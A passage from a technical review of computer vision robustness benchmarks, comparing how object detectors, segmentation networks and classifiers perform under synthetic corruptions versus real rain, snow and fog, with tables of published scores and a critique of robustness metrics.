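*COCO-O* (2023), a test of object detection on natural images, accounts for clean accuracy. Mao, Chen and colleagues collected 6,782 images from the internet and labelled them with COCO's 80 classes. The images fall into six groups: weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The weather group has 961 photographs of rain, snow and fog, with 4,509 labelled objects.

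They first fitted a line to the scores of 11 established detectors, which showed how AP on COCO-O normally rises with AP on COCO. The *effective robustness* (ER) of a detector $f$ is its distance above or below that line,

$$\mathrm{ER}(f) = \mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}}(f) - 0.45 \times \mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO}}(f).$$

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 scores 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O, so its ER is close to zero (−0.4). Replacing the ResNet-50 with PVTv2-B2, a transformer backbone, raises the scores to 45.6 and 24.9. The line predicts a COCO-O score of only 20.5 for this detector, so its ER is about 4.3. Changing the head had little effect. Michaelis and colleagues likewise inferred from synthetic corruptions that the backbone matters more than the head.

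Mao and colleagues report that scores on COCO-C track clean accuracy more closely than scores on COCO-O do, so COCO-C adds less to what the clean test already measures. But five of COCO-O's six groups are artworks or crafts, so an average over all six is a poor measure of robustness to weather. For example, the transformer detector DETR has an effective robustness (ER) of −1.8 across the six groups, meaning it scores lower than its clean accuracy predicts. On the weather photographs alone, it scores 30.0, which is 71% of its clean score, compared with 67% for Faster R-CNN.

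Five detector designs appear in both the 2019 benchmark and COCO-O, so COCO-O's weather photographs allow a rough check on the benchmark. The trained weights are not identical, but each design's two clean scores differ by at most 1.1 points. The table gives the clean and corrupted scores from 2019 next to the scores on the weather photographs.

| Detector | Clean COCO | 15 synthetic corruptions (mPC) | Real weather |
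|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 25.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 25.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 27.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 30.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 40.1 | 22.3 | 31.6 |

Cascade R-CNN has the highest clean score but ranks third both under synthetic corruption and in real weather. Across the five detectors, the real-weather score has a correlation of 0.97 with mPC and 0.75 with the clean score. The synthetic corruptions evidently measure some aspect of robustness to weather that clean accuracy misses. Five detectors are far too few to estimate these correlations reliably, and all five use closely related convolutional backbones.

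These detectors lose much more of their clean score on the synthetic benchmark than on real weather photographs. They keep between 50% and 56% of it on the synthetic benchmark, but between 67% and 77% on COCO-O's photographs of rain, snow and fog. The synthetic result is a plain average over 15 corruptions, which include noise and JPEG compression as well as weather.

Mao and colleagues object to synthetic test images in general because a program can't easily change an object's pose or shape, and because it leaves artefacts that no natural photograph contains. They also report that COCO-O has a larger *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) from ordinary COCO images than COCO-C does, 132 compared with 41. FID compares the statistics of a network's features over two sets of images. Most of COCO-O consists of drawings, paintings and handmade objects, so a large distance is expected, and it doesn't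 make the dataset a better test of weather.

The objection about artefacts is more serious, but natural images don't isolate the effect of weather. The photographs in COCO-O's weather group come from search engines, and they show different objects in different places from those in COCO. A lower score could come from snow on the lens, smaller objects or unusual scenes, and the data can't separate these causes. Synthetic corruption can show which kind of weather a detector handles badly, but COCO-O's weather group can't, because it mixes rain, snow and fog.

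Training on stylized images raises Faster R-CNN's score on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4 and lowers its score on clean images by 1.3 points. The COCO-O gain isn't good evidence that a method developed on synthetic corruptions also works on natural images, because COCO-O contains 954 paintings, which stylized training images resemble. The relevant figure would be the gain on the weather photographs alone.

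Researchers could use ACDC's paired photographs to compare synthetic corruption with real bad weather on the same streets and with the same camera. They could label the clear-weather photographs, corrupt them synthetically, and score each model on the clear, corrupted and real bad-weather images. Some differences would remain, because the traffic changes between recordings and the ACDC team mounted the camera in front of the windscreen for the clear photographs but behind it for fog, rain and snow.

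### Newer comparisons

Several studies from 2026 judge synthetic weather images against real photographs. They disagree on whether the synthetic images should look like real ones, produce the same ranking of models, or help a model learn.

*CrowdCC* calibrates its synthetic rain and snow against labelled photographs of crowds in bad weather. For each kind of weather, the team chose two image statistics that distinguish it from clear conditions. Every severity level must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on both statistics. This prevents implausibly heavy weather, which the standard severity levels do not prevent. The team acknowledges that this calibration does not test whether model rankings carry over to real weather.

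*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) also compares appearance. It uses FID and one other measure to test how close several synthetic datasets, including Foggy Cityscapes, come to ACDC, which it treats as the gold standard. The images from its own generator come closest in most kinds of weather. But an image can look wrong and still be a good test. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that synthetic snow looks quite different from real snow to a human observer, yet it gave their highest correlation.

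*Failure or Drift?* (2026) studies systems that work out a camera's path and build a map from its video. It judges synthetic corruptions by whether they cause the same kinds of failure and put methods in the same order as real conditions do. The errors are not expected to be the same size. That is a sensible limit on what a correlation can support, though the task is harder than segmentation because an error in one frame can affect all later ones.

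If synthetic weather captures what makes real weather difficult, training on it should improve performance in real weather. Early results on ACDC's fog images were discouraging. SFSU, a method trained on Foggy Cityscapes, scored 45.6, slightly below the 46.4 of RefineNet, a network trained on ordinary Cityscapes. CMAda, which also learned from real foggy photographs of Zurich, reached 51.2. DMAda, trained on real night images, reached 50.7 in fog, so training on real images of adverse conditions may have mattered more than the type of condition.

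*Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) reports a better result for rain, using a simulation that adds wet surfaces as well as streaks. Training on these images improved segmentation of real rainy scenes in ACDC and had little effect on clear-weather scores. The largest gains were mostly for ground classes such as road and pavement, whose appearance changes most when wet. Scores on images from two earlier methods of adding rain stayed close to those in clear weather, so a model could score well on such images and still perform poorly on wet roads.

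The same rain images did not consistently improve object detection on ACDC. The detector detects eight classes, such as cars, people and bicycles, and has no class for the road. Its backbone, a large DINOv2, was also pretrained on a huge image collection and may have had less to gain. A rain simulation can therefore be informative for segmentation but add little for detection, even on the same streets.

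## How the results compare with image classification

Segmentation and detection models can respond differently to the same rain images, so results from image classification may not hold for either task. Those results still matter because most detectors and segmentation networks start from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet classification.

### What ImageNet-C found about classifiers

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared classifiers by clean error, mCE (error under corruption, relative to AlexNet's) and relative mCE (the increase in error caused by corruption, relative to AlexNet's increase). Lower is better in every column.

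| Classifier | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Clean error nearly halves from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and mCE falls by almost a quarter, but relative mCE ends slightly higher. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness itself barely changed, and that the gains on corrupted images came mostly from better overall accuracy.

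Although the average is steady, the results for individual corruptions change greatly. ResNet-50 loses fewer points than AlexNet under brightness (62% as many) and fog (79%), but more under JPEG compression (132%) and elastic transformation (146%).

The finding also does not extend to DenseNets, which feed each layer's output to many later layers, or to ResNeXts. Both lose fewer points than AlexNet. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones. In both families, the larger network is better on all three measures.

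Multigrid networks, which process an image at several resolutions in every layer, have an mCE of 73.3 despite a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 (24.6%). Their advantage is clearest under noise. Pyramid pooling in DeepLabv3+ also combines several scales, but it raised clean and corrupted scores by similar amounts. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that the pooling comes after the backbone, when noise has already affected the features.

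Evening out the images' local contrast before classifying them lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5, but applying a denoising filter raised it to 82.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich suspect that the filter removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

### The same pattern with opposite conclusions

Michaelis and colleagues found much the same pattern in detectors but drew the opposite conclusion. Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points with almost every backbone. Michaelis and colleagues compared the share of the clean score that a model keeps (rPC), and concluded that robustness increases with backbone capacity. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared points lost, so they took a roughly constant loss to mean that robustness had not improved.

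The table gives both measures for four pairs of models. The classifiers' accuracies are calculated from the published corruption errors. The segmentation scores are averages over all of Kamann and Rother's corruptions except lens blur. The last column is the error under corruption divided by the clean error, where error is 100 minus the score.

| Task | Model | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Share kept | Error ratio |
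|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | AlexNet | 56.5 | 21.1 | 35.4 | 37% | 1.81 |
| | ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 51% | 2.55 |
| Detection | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% | 1.28 |
| | Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% | 1.36 |
| Segmentation, DeepLabv3+ | MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 33.4 | 38.6 | 46% | 2.38 |
| | Xception-71 | 78.6 | 45.1 | 33.5 | 57% | 2.57 |
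| Segmentation, other networks | ICNet | 65.9 | 28.5 | 37.4 | 43% | 2.10 |
| | GSCNN | 80.9 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 49% | 3.16 |

In every pair, the more accurate model keeps a larger share of its clean score, which makes it look more robust, but its error also grows by a larger factor, which makes it look less robust. The pairs differ only in points lost. The more accurate model loses slightly more points among the classifiers, about the same number among the detectors, fewer within DeepLabv3+ and more among the other segmentation networks.

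Relative mCE and rCD are both based on points lost. If Faster R-CNN were the reference model, Hybrid Task Cascade would have an rCD of 17.9 / 18.1 = 99%, which means almost no gain in robustness. Its CD, which does not subtract the clean error, would be 67.3 / 81.8 = 82%.

Whether to compare models by the points they lose or by the share of their clean score they keep depends on what the corruption does to the test set. If it makes a random half of the images unreadable, every model loses half its score. A more accurate model then loses more points without being more fragile, so the share kept is the fairer measure. If the corruption hides only easy objects that every model found in the clean images, every model loses the same number of points. More accurate models then keep a larger share of their scores, even though they cope no better with the corruption.

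Under the first assumption, ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet. If it kept only 37% of its clean accuracy, as AlexNet does, it would score 28 on corrupted images instead of 39. Under the second, Hendrycks and Dietterich are right that robustness changed little. Real corruptions fit neither assumption exactly, so a constant value on one measure is weak evidence that robustness has stayed the same.

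### Is segmentation different?

Kamann and Rother contrast segmentation with image classification because DeepLabv3+ usually becomes more robust as its score on clean images rises. Their six other networks don't show this trend, and Kamann and Rother compare those networks with classifiers. The contrast is therefore at least as much between DeepLabv3+ and other networks as between the two tasks.

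The contrast with classification also depends on which classifiers are compared. Kamann and Rother refer to the models from AlexNet to ResNet. From ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-101, however, clean error and relative mCE both fall, as clean error and rCD do in DeepLabv3+. The abstract of the journal version, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions*, does not list this contrast among its main findings.

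More recent results for segmentation and detection look rather like the early ones for classification. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, newer models have better worst-case scores, but these rise more slowly than clean scores. The number of points lost therefore grows, as it did from AlexNet to VGG, though newer models may still keep a larger share of their clean scores.

### Corruption by corruption

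The next table shows the share of the clean score that three models with a ResNet-50 backbone keep under individual corruptions. The classifier and DeepLabv3+ scores are averages over five severities, except that the DeepLabv3+ scores for noise are averages over the mildest three. The Mask R-CNN scores, from Altındiş and colleagues, are for severity 3.

| Corruption | Classifier, ImageNet | Mask R-CNN, COCO | DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes |
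|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 89% | 89% | 76% |
| JPEG | 70% | 48% | 36% |
| Fog | 60% | 78% | 73% |
| Contrast | 52% | 65% | 71% |
| Motion blur | 51% | 36% | 76% |
| Defocus blur | 51% | 42% | 74% |
| Frost | 50% | 51% | 30% |
| Snow | 43% | 46% | 16% |
| Shot noise | 35% | 46% | 13% |
| Gaussian noise | 38% | 43% | 8% |
| Impulse noise | 31% | 38% | 9% |

Noise and snow greatly reduce performance in all three tasks, while brightness has little effect. The near-total failure under noise in the last column is mostly due to the dataset, since DeepLabv3+ is much more robust to noise on PASCAL VOC.

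JPEG compression shows the clearest difference between tasks. It is the second mildest corruption for the classifier but ranks in the middle for the other two models, which keep much less of their clean scores. JPEG compresses each block of 8 × 8 pixels separately, so strong compression removes fine detail within blocks and leaves false edges between them. A frog that fills the picture is still recognizable, but a distant pedestrian may be only one or two blocks wide, which makes the person harder to recognize.

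Some of the loss on Cityscapes may come from its training images, which are PNG files without compression artefacts, whereas ImageNet and COCO consist largely of JPEGs. This difference could help explain why DeepLabv3+ does worse than Mask R-CNN, but not why Mask R-CNN does worse than the classifier.

Blur also seems to hurt small objects in particular. The defocus disc covers a smaller share of a COCO photograph than of an ImageNet crop, yet Mask R-CNN keeps less of its score than the classifier does. On Cityscapes, blur has a much weaker effect on mIoU, which depends mainly on large areas within each class. Kamann and Rother report that blur increases errors especially for distant objects, and that networks overlook people or confuse them with riders. Large areas can be mislabelled too, as in one of their blurred examples, where the network labels long stretches of road as pavement.

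Small objects are a problem partly because the same boundary error lowers their IoU more. Suppose blur makes a model draw each side of a bounding box two pixels too far in. For a pedestrian of 100 by 200 pixels, the predicted box is 96 by 196 and the IoU is 0.94, which passes nine of COCO's ten thresholds. For a pedestrian of 10 by 20 pixels, the predicted box is 6 by 16 and the IoU is 0.48, which fails all ten. A classifier could still label both correctly, since it doesn't have to locate them.

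### Does a robust classifier make a robust detector?

If robustness lay mostly in the backbone, researchers could make a classifier robust once and reuse it in any detector or segmentation network. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this with four backbones:

- an ordinary ResNet-50;
- a ResNet-50 trained with ANT, in which a second network learns to produce harmful noise;
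- a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAug+, which combines AugMix with distortions from randomly altered image-processing networks;
- Swin-T, a small transformer of about the same size, with ordinary training.

They added a Mask R-CNN head for detection on COCO and a UPerNet head for segmentation on ADE20K. In the first experiment, they froze the backbone and trained only the head, so the backbone kept its ImageNet weights. The table gives the percentage of the clean score lost under each group of corruptions. The last column weights each group by its number of corruptions.

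| Task | Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 29.3 |
| | ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 23.9 |
| | ResNet-50, DeepAug+ | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| | Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 | 21.3 |
| Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| | ResNet-50, ANT | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 20.1 |
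| | ResNet-50, DeepAug+ | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| | Swin-T | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 17.2 |

(The losses for detection are much smaller than the 50% that Michaelis and colleagues measured. Yamada and Otani's formula averages over corruptions but not over severity levels, so they may have used a mild one.)

Robustness gained in image classification clearly carries over to detection and segmentation when the backbone is frozen. DeepAug+ reduces the performance loss from corruption by more than a third in both tasks. ANT, which trains only against noise, reduces the loss under noise most and makes almost no difference under weather corruptions in segmentation. This fits Mintun and colleagues' argument that augmentation helps most against corruptions that resemble it.

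Researchers usually train the backbone together with the head because this gives better scores on clean images. When Yamada and Otani did so, both robust ResNets still lost less performance under corruption than the ordinary ResNet, but Swin-T lost the least in both detection and segmentation. On ImageNet-C, DeepAug+ was the most robust of the four backbones. A ranking of classifiers therefore does not reliably predict which backbone will make the most robust detector.

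Yamada and Otani's explanation is that the robustness gained from augmentation is stored in the weights, which further training overwrites, while the architecture stays unchanged. This makes sense, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. They trained the Swin models with the settings from the Swin paper and the ResNets mostly with the toolbox's defaults. The standard ImageNet recipe for Swin also includes strong augmentation, such as blending pairs of images, so Swin-T's "ordinary" training differs from ResNet-50's. A ResNet-50 trained with Swin's recipe would be a better control.

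Changing tasks may not be the main obstacle either. When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the backbones on CIFAR-10, another classification dataset, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust. Robustness from ImageNet transferred better to detection than to CIFAR-10, perhaps because CIFAR-10's images are so small.

### Robustness that comes from a lower clean score

Two of Yamada and Otani's other experiments show how a percentage loss can mislead. In one, they fine-tuned a robust ResNet-50 at different learning rates, expecting lower rates to preserve more of its robustness. At lower rates, the COCO detector lost a smaller percentage of its score, but it scored lower on both clean and corrupted images.

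In the other, Yamada and Otani used four ResNet-50s trained against adversarial attacks of increasing strength. The one trained against the weakest attacks was the most robust on ImageNet-C, yet it lost the largest share of its clean score on corrupted COCO and ADE20K images. They conclude that adversarial training does not help robustness to transfer. However, the networks trained against stronger attacks also had lower clean scores on the new tasks, which makes a small percentage loss easier to achieve. The networks' scores on corrupted images would show which backbone a user should choose.

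Yamada and Otani also compared three sizes of Swin. Larger models generally lost less performance on corrupted images, but Swin-B did worse than the smaller Swin-S when both were pretrained only on ImageNet-1K. When pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22K, Swin-B did better than Swin-S on ADE20K. An architecture's robustness thus depends partly on having enough training data.

### Other evidence on transfer

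Adding stylized images to ImageNet training lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, a gain of roughly 15% in accuracy on corrupted images. When Michaelis and colleagues used a backbone with this kind of pretraining in Faster R-CNN, its score on corrupted images rose by 11% on PASCAL VOC but by only 3% on COCO.

ResNeXt's advantage over ResNet is also smaller in detection. As a classifier, ResNeXt-101 loses about 28 points under corruption, compared with 37 for ResNet-50. In Faster R-CNN, the losses are almost the same, at 17.8 points for ResNeXt-101 and 18.1 for ResNet-50. ResNeXt-101 still keeps a larger share of its clean performance than ResNet-50, about 64% versus 51% in classification and 56% versus 50% in detection.

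The frozen experiment is more relevant now than it was in 2022, when Yamada and Otani described freezing as uncommon. Researchers now often freeze very large backbones such as DINOv3 and train only a small head, so further training cannot erase the backbone's robustness. The result for frozen ResNets suggests that ImageNet-C scores should be more informative for such systems, but a test with several current backbones is needed to confirm this.

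### Real changes of scene and calibrated confidence

Segmentation results under natural shifts are another reason not to treat robustness as a by-product of accuracy. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, De Jorge and colleagues (2023) trained models on Cityscapes and tested them on Cityscapes, IDD (Indian streets) and ACDC (bad weather). Recent models' lead over ResNet-based ones grew with the size of the shift. Two transformer models, SETR and Segmenter, were among the best on ACDC although they were not significantly better than the ResNet baseline on Cityscapes. Their advantage on ACDC therefore can't come from higher clean accuracy, although it could come from their pretraining as well as their architecture.

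A segmentation model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the pixels it labels with 80% confidence should be labeled correctly. De Jorge and colleagues found that calibration in segmentation had improved far less than robustness, contrary to what Minderer and colleagues had found earlier for classifiers. A newer network may therefore label more of a snowy street correctly, but its confidence may not be a much better guide to which labels are wrong.

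In *Reliability Benchmarks for Image Segmentation*, Buchanan, Dusenberry and colleagues (2022) test both whether segmentation models stay accurate under several existing and new distribution shifts and whether they can flag inputs they can't label reliably. They argue that a good mIoU on the Cityscapes validation set is not enough to judge a model for real-world use.

The link between synthetic and natural robustness may also differ between tasks. For image classification, Taori and colleagues found that synthetic robustness transfers little, if at all, to natural shifts, a finding cited in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Can We Use Synthetic Data?* (a different paper from de Jorge and colleagues' study). Agnihotri and colleagues' correlation for segmentation looks more encouraging, but it includes the effect of clean accuracy, whereas Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness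 beyond what clean accuracy predicts carries over. Because only Taori and colleagues controlled for clean accuracy, the two results don't show that synthetic corruptions are a better guide to natural robustness for segmentation than for classification.
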